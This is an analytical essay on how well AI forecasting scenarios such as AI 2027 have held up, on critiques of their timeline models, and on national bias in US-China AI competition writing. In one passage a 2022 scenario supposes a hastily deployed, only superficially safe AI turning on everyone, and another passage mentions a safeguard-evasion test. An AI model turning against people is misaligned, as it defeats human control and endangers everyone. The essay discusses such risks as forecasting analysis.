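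*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a LessWrong post, extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 claims, 19 were right, and the share fell from 7 in 9 in the first year to 7 in 16 in the third. Claims about technology were generally more accurate than claims about society. Kokotajlo correctly expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but wrongly expected many new chip factories to ease the shortage.

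The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims were easy or vague, such as the claim that hype was building in 2022. In the scenario, the hype begins to fade in 2024 and chatbots gain users more slowly. The post lists this as one of the worst misses, but a reader commented that it seemed "completely on the money". When an AI model graded claims with the same instructions, its scores differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 19 out of 35 could easily have been a few points higher or lower.

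A good record for one scenario is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people notice and grade the scenarios that did well. If 50 people had each written a story about the 2020s in 2021, the most accurate story would have looked impressive even if all 50 people were guessing. Kokotajlo's record is still some evidence, since the claims were specific and few other people were making them. A fairer test would grade every such scenario from the same year.

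*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027, has had a more mixed reception. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of its eight major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that open models would fade. The essay's argument about geopolitics depends partly on how much of a lead the top American laboratories can keep, so this mistake matters more than a count of one in eight suggests.

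*AI 2027* is easier to grade because its authors included numbers for that purpose. They graded it themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and published a spreadsheet. They scored each quantity by how fast it had moved compared with the scenario, so 100 per cent would mean exactly on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
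| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Averaging over categories of prediction, they put overall progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but they preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace but conceded that some were already true at publication.

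In August 2026 the team repeated the exercise in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and arrived at 70 to 90 per cent. The team had also dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had come in low, so the rise does not by itself show that AI progress had sped up. The team found the scenario's account of early 2026, when coding becomes automated, "very on-point", but the account of mid-2026, which is mostly about China, was more of a miss.

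The grade for the scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research may be too harsh. The predicted figure was much too high, mainly because the team had overestimated the speed-up at the start. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later ran an experiment in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a comment that the speed-up had grown a good deal during 2025, but from a lower base than it had assumed.

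Authors who grade their own work have an interest in the result, so the opinion of people who disagreed with them is worth more. Forecasters at FutureSearch had adapted the AI 2027 models before publication and expected superhuman coders to take longer to arrive. The scenario had seemed far-fetched to them, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to what had happened.

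These grades are weak evidence about the ending. The scenario's early chapters mostly extend trends, while its later ones depend on how a superhuman AI and two frightened governments behave. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance of coming true. After the first five steps come true, that chance rises to 33 per cent, so the story is still more likely to fail than to come true. A good start might also show that the author understands the subject, which would raise the chances of the later steps, but skill at predicting revenue may not carry over to predicting a coup.

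### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timeline

The 2027 date had a supporting model, with code and graphs in an appendix. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The physicist accepts that 2027 could be worth writing a story about, but objects that the appendix made the story look like the result of rigorous research.

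The model starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This was about 15 minutes in early 2025 and had been doubling every few months. The modellers estimated what time horizon would correspond to a superhuman coder and calculated when AI would reach it.

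They gave about 40 per cent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. After n doublings, the time that has passed is

t = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

where T₀ is the 4.5 months of the first doubling. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t approaches 45 months. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years, and the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. This happens whatever the starting point. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the likeliest date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved out to 2035.

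titotal acknowledges that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But using one that way requires evidence, and METR's data came from only 11 models. titotal fitted two curves that matched the data about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with some plausible justification, the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from within a year to never.

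titotal also found that parts of the appendix did not describe the code. The team had fitted a curve to scores on a benchmark of research engineering, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that the team had shared as its prediction did not come from the model at all.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, promised to clarify the appendix and paid titotal $500 under their scheme for rewarding corrections. They disagreed that the main conclusion was wrong. Without the superexponential curve, the model still gave superhuman coders more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a revised version gave about 25 to 40 per cent. Lifland at first wrote that the critique would not move their median significantly, but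 later edited this to say it plausibly would.

titotal and Lifland disagree mainly about what to do when data are scarce. titotal thinks that a model without strong evidence or theory behind it should not guide decisions, and that adding parameters makes it worse. Lifland thinks that a forecaster should include every factor that matters, estimate the unmeasured ones by judgement, and publish the least bad model so that others can improve it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the substance of titotal's critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

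Lifland's position is reasonable for forecasters, who have to give some estimate, but titotal's point matters more for readers. A simulation whose key numbers come from its makers' judgement is a careful statement of what they believe. It deserves the same weight as their opinion, and the graphs add little further evidence. Lifland accepted that the timelines appendix lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on such judgements, and said he might add a disclaimer.

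The team's later forecasts shifted substantially in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced had. Within about three months, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, when they had previously thought it was behind. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of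 their model had put the probability of such a large acceleration by November at under 4 per cent.

This is awkward for both sides. titotal's confidence that AI could not set off an explosion of progress through software alone now looks much less justified. But titotal had also warned that the uncertainty ranges in the *AI 2027* forecasts, though wide, were still far too narrow, and the model's successor had just been wrong in the direction that few of its critics were worried about.

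## When assuming that one country leads becomes national bias

To judge whether an author was fair to a rival country, readers have to look separately at the reasons for each claim the author makes about a national lead. Events can show whether a forecaster put the automation of coding in the right year, but not whether the forecaster was fair, since a prejudiced author may guess correctly and an open-minded one may be wrong.

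### Four statements about an American lead

Readers often run together four statements about an American lead in AI:

- an assumption: "Suppose the US leads."
- a forecast: "The US will probably lead."
- a preference: "It would be better if the US led."
- a recommendation: "The US should act to keep its lead."

An author can explore a scenario in which the United States leads without expecting that outcome, and can expect it without wanting it. A forecaster in Beijing, for example, may expect the United States to lead but wish that it wouldn't.

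Someone who prefers an American lead may still oppose a measure to secure it. Suppose an official thinks an American lead would be 10 points better for the world than a Chinese one (the numbers are invented). A proposed measure would raise the chance of an American lead from 60 to 80 per cent, which adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. But it would also raise the chance of a war from 2 to 5 per cent. A war would subtract 100 points, so the added risk subtracts 0.03 × 100 = 3. The official should reject the measure, but can still prefer an American lead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of ignoring this kind of risk. Steps that one country considers defensive can look like aggression to another, which then arms itself.

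Official documents often make a recommendation without stating the assumptions behind it. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that "we must win the AI competition". An essay published by the AI Now Institute treats the commission's report as the prime example of "AI nationalism", which ties a country's supremacy to its AI. In the phrase "must win", the commission assumes that a US win is preferable and names no sacrifice that would be too great.

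### Alarmism, threat inflation, jingoism and xenophobia

Alarmism, or exaggerating a danger, is not always a national bias. Someone who announces without evidence that AI will kill everyone by next summer is alarmist but not biased against any country. Threat inflation is overestimating a rival's capability or hostile intent relative to the evidence available at the time. If the rival later turns out to be harmless, that does not prove that those who feared it inflated the threat.

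Jingoism goes beyond preferring one's own nation to treating its dominance as good in itself. An author can encourage xenophobia, the fear or dislike of people because they are foreign, without insulting anybody. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, argues that talk of an AI arms race presents China and the United States as opposed civilisations, which makes cooperation between them seem impossible. It also traces this talk to older European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China.

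| Statement | What it needs | Bias it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A lead that is possible | None by itself, though the story built on it can show any |
| Forecast | Evidence about chips, talent, money and models | Overconfidence about one's own side, or threat inflation if the forecast is that the rival will lead |
| Preference | A comparison of how each country would use a lead | Any of the four, depending on the reasons |
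| Recommendation | A preference, plus evidence that the policy works and is worth its cost | Any of the four, and especially alarmism about deadlines |

Wanting one country to lead is not jingoism if the preference rests on evidence. A Norwegian might want the United States to lead because American courts can overrule the president and American newspapers can expose what the government does with AI. If the courts and newspapers lost that power, the Norwegian would have to reconsider, whereas a jingoist would still want the United States to lead because their preference never depended on those institutions.

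The same distinction applies to people who fear an American lead. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in China in September. Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide this. This is a reasoned preference, and others can check whether the two companies publish their best models. But Liu also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. This comparison is alarmist, and Zhang calls it abhorrent.

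### The 2022 post that assumes an American lead

The 2022 LessWrong post begins with an essay by Holden Karnofsky about how huge numbers of copied human-level AIs could defeat humanity. Its author objected that the essay set all AIs against all humans and left out the countries that would own the AIs. The post therefore adds two countries in a "toy world". It assumes that the United States has a lasting lead in AI research and semiconductors, because America and its European and East Asian allies were ahead in designing and making chips at the time. The author noted that this might change, and that the chart could be drawn with "China winning" or with the two countries tied.

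Up to this point, the American lead is only an assumption. It becomes a forecast when the author describes American success without a fight as a "high-probability case". There was reasonable evidence for the lead in 2022, and the United States was still ahead in the tests of late 2026.

The post shows little preference for either country. The winner may deploy an AI that is only superficially safe, because it was racing, and the AI may then turn on everyone. A jingoistic story would instead treat an American victory as the happy ending. Careful safety work has its best chance if the two countries cooperate, in what the author calls an "AI condominium". The post also contains nothing about the character of Chinese people. Its author was right to say that the choice of leader was not jingoistic or xenophobic.

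The weakness is in who starts the trouble. The post works through three trajectories:

- China threatens economic sanctions or a strike on AI facilities. The United States ignores the threat, and China backs down.
- China makes a similar threat and is ignored again, but then works covertly to steal the technology or slow the Americans down. The United States retaliates in a "proportionately covert or restrained manner", and China catches up.
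- China makes the threat and then attacks with missiles, nuclear weapons or a large cyber operation, which starts a general war.

In all three worked trajectories, China threatens, steals or attacks, and the United States either ignores this or responds to it. None of them passes through the chart's box for an American strike, although the author's assumptions allow for either country to use force.

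One innocent explanation is that China is behind in the story, and the country losing a race has more to gain from disrupting it. If that is the reason, the United States would issue the threats in a version where China leads. The author also wrote the later trajectories by editing the first, so the pattern may come from one decision rather than three.

But a leader has reasons to strike too, since it may want to stop a rival from catching up while it still can. Some of the post's own examples are of this kind. As examples of sabotage of another country's programme, the author cites cyberattacks on Iran involving the United States and Israel, including Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The author also thought the American chip controls of October 2022 seemed largely intended to contain China's progress. In a fourth trajectory, American spies might discover in 2035 that China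 has stolen the best model's weights and will have the model running within four months. The president might then order an attack on the Chinese data centre. This trajectory would require no assumptions beyond those the post already makes.

Together, the three stories therefore mildly inflate the threat, although each is possible. The author does not claim special knowledge of Beijing and called an earlier post on the subject, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, "very much a non-specialist view".

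The disclaimer helps with some of this. The author explains there that they chose the leader for convenience, and mentions redrawing the chart, which encourages readers to choose differently. The author also helps by warning that the recent chip controls might have coloured the scenarios and that the emphasis on military motives might be too pessimistic. But the disclaimer only addresses the choice of leader and doesn't supply the missing trajectory. Carroll's experiment with the 1976 election suggests that people find an event more likely once they have imagined it, and readers of the post imagine China making the first threat three times. A disclaimer is also only evidence of what an author intended, since an author who had absorbed a prejudice without noticing could sincerely write the same sentence.

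### Nuclear orientalism

According to a note in the 2022 post, readers who trust the United States to build AI carefully may "reasonably or chauvinistically" think otherwise of China, Russia or India. For comparison, the note cites "nuclear orientalism", an idea from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson.

In *Orientalism and the Arms Race*, Gusterson (1991) examines how people in the West talk about Third World countries that "try to behave like us" by seeking nuclear weapons. "Orientalism" refers to the literary critic Edward Said's argument that Western writers describe the East as their own opposite, impulsive and emotional where "we" are rational and disciplined. In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?*, Gusterson (2006) takes common arguments against letting poorer countries have the bomb and applies them to the countries that already have it.

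One argument was that India should spend its money on schools and food. Gusterson replied that in the 1990s the United States spent 4 per cent of its national product on its military, compared with India's 2.8 per cent, while by one estimate two million Americans were homeless. Another argument was that India and Pakistan are too close together for safety, whereas American and Soviet leaders would have had half an hour's warning of a missile. Gusterson pointed out that missiles launched from home soil would have given that much warning, but missiles on submarines near the enemy's coast and the American Jupiter missiles would not.

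He objected that people applied such criticisms to one side only, but he did not claim that they were always wrong about India. Nuclear orientalism is therefore more useful as a test than as an accusation, because someone who applies the same standard to both countries may still find a difference between them.

The dividing line has also moved since then. China was one of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear powers in 1970, and Gusterson wrote that American experts thought they could live with the weapons of all five. Inkstick's *Oriental is for rugs not for foreign policy* extends his idea to American views of China, describing a belief that America's government is "democratic, fair, and stable" and China's is "authoritarian, evil, and destined to fail any minute now". Evidence can support the word "authoritarian", because anyone can check whether a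 government holds competitive elections and censors the press, but there is no way to check "evil". "Destined to fail any minute now" is a forecast that becomes less credible the longer the government survives.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The 2022 post mostly assumes an American lead, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) expresses a preference for one and recommends policies to secure it. The company published the paper on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived.

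| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| Chips | The US closes the gaps in its export controls, and Chinese chipmakers stay years behind. | Chinese companies keep getting American chips by smuggling, by renting foreign data centres and through looser controls. |
| Use at home | AI brings the US unprecedented growth. | China puts slightly weaker models to better use in its economy and army. |
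| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a narrow group of autocracies. | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries. |
| Hacking | American defences improve, and the AI lead deters aggression. | Chinese military hackers get further into infrastructure in most countries. |

To reach scenario one, Anthropic asks the US government to tighten the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and pay for better enforcement. It also asks the government to restrict Chinese access to American models, punish unauthorized distillation, and promote American AI abroad.

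Scenario two resembles the present more than its description suggests. In 2026 the United States led by roughly four to eight months, and in scenario two it still leads by "a few months". Anthropic's summary describes Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but the full scenario does not include this. The choice is therefore between a long American lead and a short one. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* wrongly presents the long lead as the existing one, describing scenario one as the United States keeping "its 12- to 24-month lead".

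Reaching such a lead would require a large change. Suppose that the lead was six months in mid-2026 and that American progress is steady. A 12-month lead by mid-2028 would mean that Chinese laboratories had made only 18 months' worth of American progress in those 24 months, or 75 per cent of the American pace. A 24-month lead would mean that they had made only six months' worth, or 25 per cent.

Anthropic expects this mainly because of chips. One analysis it cites found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that with stronger controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. These figures make a longer lead plausible but do not establish how long it would be, because Kimi K2.5 almost matched GPT-5 with an estimated one eleventh of the computing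 power. Anthropic would answer that distillation and smuggled chips made this possible, which is why it wants to stop both. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The preference for an American lead rests on evidence about the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a large scale in Xinjiang. Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and policing, and that AI could remove this limit. It also argues that Chinese developers take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek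 model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Critics can check these claims because they concern conduct. The claims support preferring American developers for preventing misuse, but they provide little evidence about which country would better control a superhuman AI.

Anthropic also distinguishes the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people. It "deeply respects the Chinese people" and the achievements of Chinese AI researchers, hopes for peaceful relations, and is concerned about any powerful authoritarian system with frontier AI. This distinction clears the paper of xenophobia, and it is substantive because the people the Chinese government watches in Xinjiang are themselves Chinese citizens.

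The distinction is harder to maintain in practice. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as under the party's "jurisdiction and control" and calls the whole industry in scenario two "CCP-controlled", so even a start-up that makes a translation app counts as part of the party's effort. The restrictions also affect individuals. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world if owners based in China or another restricted region hold a majority. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore therefore loses access whatever its staff think of the party. The policy has a security reason, since a parent company could get the model through its subsidiary, but it still disadvantages the staff. Zhang finds that some Chinese researchers now think only anti-Chinese ideology drives the American AI community. Zhang thinks this view underestimates how sincerely Amodei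 and others believe in democracy.

### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies affect the rise and fall of great powers, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares Anthropic to a church throughout, which is entertaining but does not bear on whether the assumptions are true.

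Ding first objects to the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the forecast is 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says that people have been promising human-level AI in two years ever since. This is partly a misreading, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. The objection is also weaker now that Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. But Ding is right that the deadline affects the policy. Export controls may push China into building its own advanced chip industry, which matters little if AI has decisive effects by 2028 but a great deal if its main effects are ten or more years away.

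The second assumption is fast diffusion, meaning that new capabilities soon come into wide use. Anthropic expects governments to put new military capabilities into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding's research covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, which change many industries, as electricity did, and which took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. A whole army would have far more to reorganise than the small team in Ding's recent example from OpenAI. Three engineers there built a software product without writing any code by hand, but for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents.

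A reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book replied that the post does not take seriously how fast AI might improve and, apart from one sentence, dismisses the possibility of AI improving itself. This objection is stronger now that METR has estimated that AI helped to double Anthropic's rate of progress. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help people install it, by writing the software that connects it to existing systems. Even with faster invention, though, countries still have to train soldiers and replace old equipment.

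The two sides are probably right about different uses of AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws in software, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Hacking capabilities can therefore spread in weeks, at least to organisations with skilled staff. Anthropic's evidence on drone swarms is weaker. Ding says that its source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where military development cycles have shortened, and that there is a lot of evidence that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

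Anthropic also assumes that if Chinese models are nearly as good, China will put them to better use. Ding has the better evidence on this point. China has large cloud-computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding's research finds that the American military makes more efficient use of civilian technology. Cloud computing may be a poor guide to AI, which needs less specialist knowledge to use. But the paper's case for China's advantage relies largely on Beijing's plans and priorities, and companies can be slow to carry out a government's plans.

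The most serious objection is that the paper offers only two futures. Ding thinks it is a large leap to conclude that repression will become entrenched around the world if China keeps pace in AI. Many Americans once expected the internet to make China democratic, and Ding thinks Anthropic makes the same mistake in the other direction. Anthropic's evidence is that Chinese surveillance exports have helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese-style internet infrastructure would increase repression by governments that have not already embraced it. Both can be true, because Chinese technology could strengthen existing dictatorships without turning democracies into dictatorships. That would still be harmful, but much less so than a world under authoritarian rules.

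Customers can also combine American and Chinese technology. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Two scenarios cannot show such mixtures. They also leave out a short American lead combined with an agreement between the two governments, and a long American lead that a US government uses to watch its own citizens.

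Chinese analysts have raised this last possibility. American officials have long warned that Chinese law can compel companies to help the state. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that Chinese commentators now ask how far anyone can trust American AI if the US government can compel access to it too. Anthropic was itself in a legal battle with the US government when it published *2028*. The US has courts that can hear such a case, which is a real difference between the two countries and a reason to prefer an American lead. *2028* would have been more convincing if it had discussed how well those courts could still restrain the government once it had a decisive advantage in AI.

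Ding responds to the remaining three assumptions in footnotes. Anthropic claims that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the party would have had first access to it. Ding thinks this is partly valid because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply, though a study found those rules ambiguous.

Ding responds to the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation by saying that a company that recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books shouldn't be the one to complain. This may be a fair point about hypocrisy, but the claim could still be true. How much distillation has contributed remains unsettled.

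The last assumption is that a close race makes developers less careful. Ding cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors increases the danger at low capability but can reduce it at higher capability. The study varied the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it is only indirect evidence against Anthropic's position. Competition between American companies is a bigger problem for that position. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company to have less than a month of lead to spend on safety research. A two-year lead over China would not make OpenAI slow down. Ding also thinks tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants, while Anthropic believes Beijing will be more willing to cooperate if it is far behind. Neither offers direct evidence about how Chinese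 leaders would respond.

### Commercial interest and the response from China

The Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* responded to the paper about two weeks later with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The article argues that a technology company that advises Washington on containing China is "outside its lane". It attributes three commercial aims to Anthropic: to look superior by belittling Chinese companies, to weaken competitors, and to win customers abroad with Washington's help. It also reports that generating text with Anthropic's models costs two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's, and recommends that Anthropic cut its prices.

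Anthropic does have a commercial interest, and American critics have noticed it too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. All three policies in the paper would help Anthropic, by denying chips to its cheaper rivals, stopping them from learning from its models, or promoting its products overseas. But Anthropic also gives up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, and its stated reasons, to prevent automated repression and gain time for safety, match what Amodei has argued in other essays. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine.

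A motive is a reason to check a claim against independent sources, and some of the sources here are independent of Anthropic. CAISI, for instance, tested DeepSeek's safeguards, though it belongs to the department that runs the export controls. *Science and Technology Daily* does not make such a check. It sets aside "the merits of these proposals" and does not mention surveillance in Xinjiang, censorship or smuggled chips. A state newspaper could hardly discuss the first two freely, so its silence is not evidence either way.

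A similar exchange followed in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI development and continued restrictions on chip sales, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the state-backed *Global Times* saw a "Cold War playbook". Amodei denies wanting an AI cold war, but Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, thinks he is agitating for one anyway. As with the 2022 post, critics are judging the proposals rather than the stated intention.

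Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, engages more closely with the argument, agreeing that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues but finding the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei would need to explain which capabilities the lead is in, how long it lasts, and how a slightly better model becomes military domination when factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. The 2028 paper answers some of this by giving the lead in months and treating the use of AI at home and its sale abroad as separate contests. It does not explain how a 12-month lead would turn into military power.

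Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make factories and allies irrelevant. Amodei's September essay lists loss of control among the main risks of AI. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 both assume that people remain in charge of the AI, and differ in who those people are.

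## How models of a rival nation go wrong

Anthropic and its critics disagree about what the Chinese government would do if it led in AI, or if it fell far behind. Nobody has observed either situation, so both sides rely on a model of that government, a set of beliefs about what its leaders want, know and can do. Intelligence agencies made such models long before AI, and now that many archives are open, we can compare some of those models with the facts.

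### Misreading motives

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a foreign government reasons like one's own and wants the same things. Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA for decades, warned against it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In 1977, American intelligence agencies saw signs that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site. Heuer wrote that many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the signs because they thought South Africa had no enemy against which a bomb would be useful. South Africa later admitted that it had built six bombs.

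People can misread a foreign public in the same way. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. An American who gave that answer would probably be enthusiastic about AI. An essay in Asterisk argues that in China the same answer can come from fear. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that anyone who misses the next big change will be left behind and blamed for it. The survey questions are about benefits and trust, so the results can't distinguish enthusiasm from this fear. The essay's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

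Another error is to read hostility into an ambiguous act. In mid-2026 the media reported that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. Someone who already considers China hostile could see this as hoarding AI for a future conflict. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of scholars' comments on a July speech by Xi Jinping, one contributor found it unclear whether the talk of restrictions came from worry about unsafe AI or about losing know-how. All three motives would lead to the same restrictions, so the restrictions alone would not reveal which one was behind them.

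Planners can also treat the worst case as the likely one. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said after the attacks of September 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. It is sensible to prepare for an unlikely disaster, as people do when they insure their houses, but not to act as if it were certain. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China has a secret AI project ahead of every American one. That would justify paying for intelligence to look for the project. It would be a much worse reason to skip safety tests to catch up, because there is a 95 per cent chance that no such project exists.

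Finally, modellers can easily mistake a country for a single mind. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy's advisers took this for a deliberate escalation by the Soviet leadership. The same day, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Heuer thought people generally see too much central direction and too little accident and confusion in what foreign governments do.

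Discussions of China's "open-source strategy" risk treating separate company decisions as a single national plan. Graylin, who has worked in technology in China for 35 years, explains in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Alibaba published its models to sell cloud computing, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to win over developers. He adds that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. But he says the Chinese state can direct companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake. It recently pushed some leading laboratories to make their models work well on Chinese chips before releasing them.

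### Plan A's double standard

An author may also hold their own country to a different standard from its rival. *AI 2040: Plan A* does this openly. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that America is wise in the scenario "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their incentives and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them.

There are good reasons to model the two countries differently. The plan is advice to Americans, so it can assume that Americans act wisely. Not assuming Chinese goodwill also tests the plan harder, since an agreement that depended on that goodwill would be worth little to Washington. The inspections, however, treat both countries alike.

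However, the convention leaves out the risk that America might break the agreement, which would matter most to Beijing. One of Alexander's own precedents is the nuclear deal with Iran, which President Trump withdrew from in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. In the other, the New START treaty, Russia suspended its participation first. A Chinese official reading Plan A would want to know what happens if the next American president is less wise, but the main story assumes this doesn't happen. The project's supporting analysis does consider how the agreement might collapse, but most readers will remember the main story, in which America is sensible for 11 years and China needs watching.

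### Whether these errors favour hawks

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in "Why Hawks Win", a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy*, that such mistakes don't cancel out. They listed the biases that psychologists had found over 40 years and concluded that all of them favoured hawks, the advisers who distrust a rival's intentions and are readier to use force. People attribute an opponent's hostile behaviour to character and their own to circumstances. They overestimate their chances of winning, and they gamble to avoid a certain loss, which prolongs wars that are going badly.

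People also discount an offer because of who makes it. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan for large nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Ninety per cent of those told that the plan came from President Reagan thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

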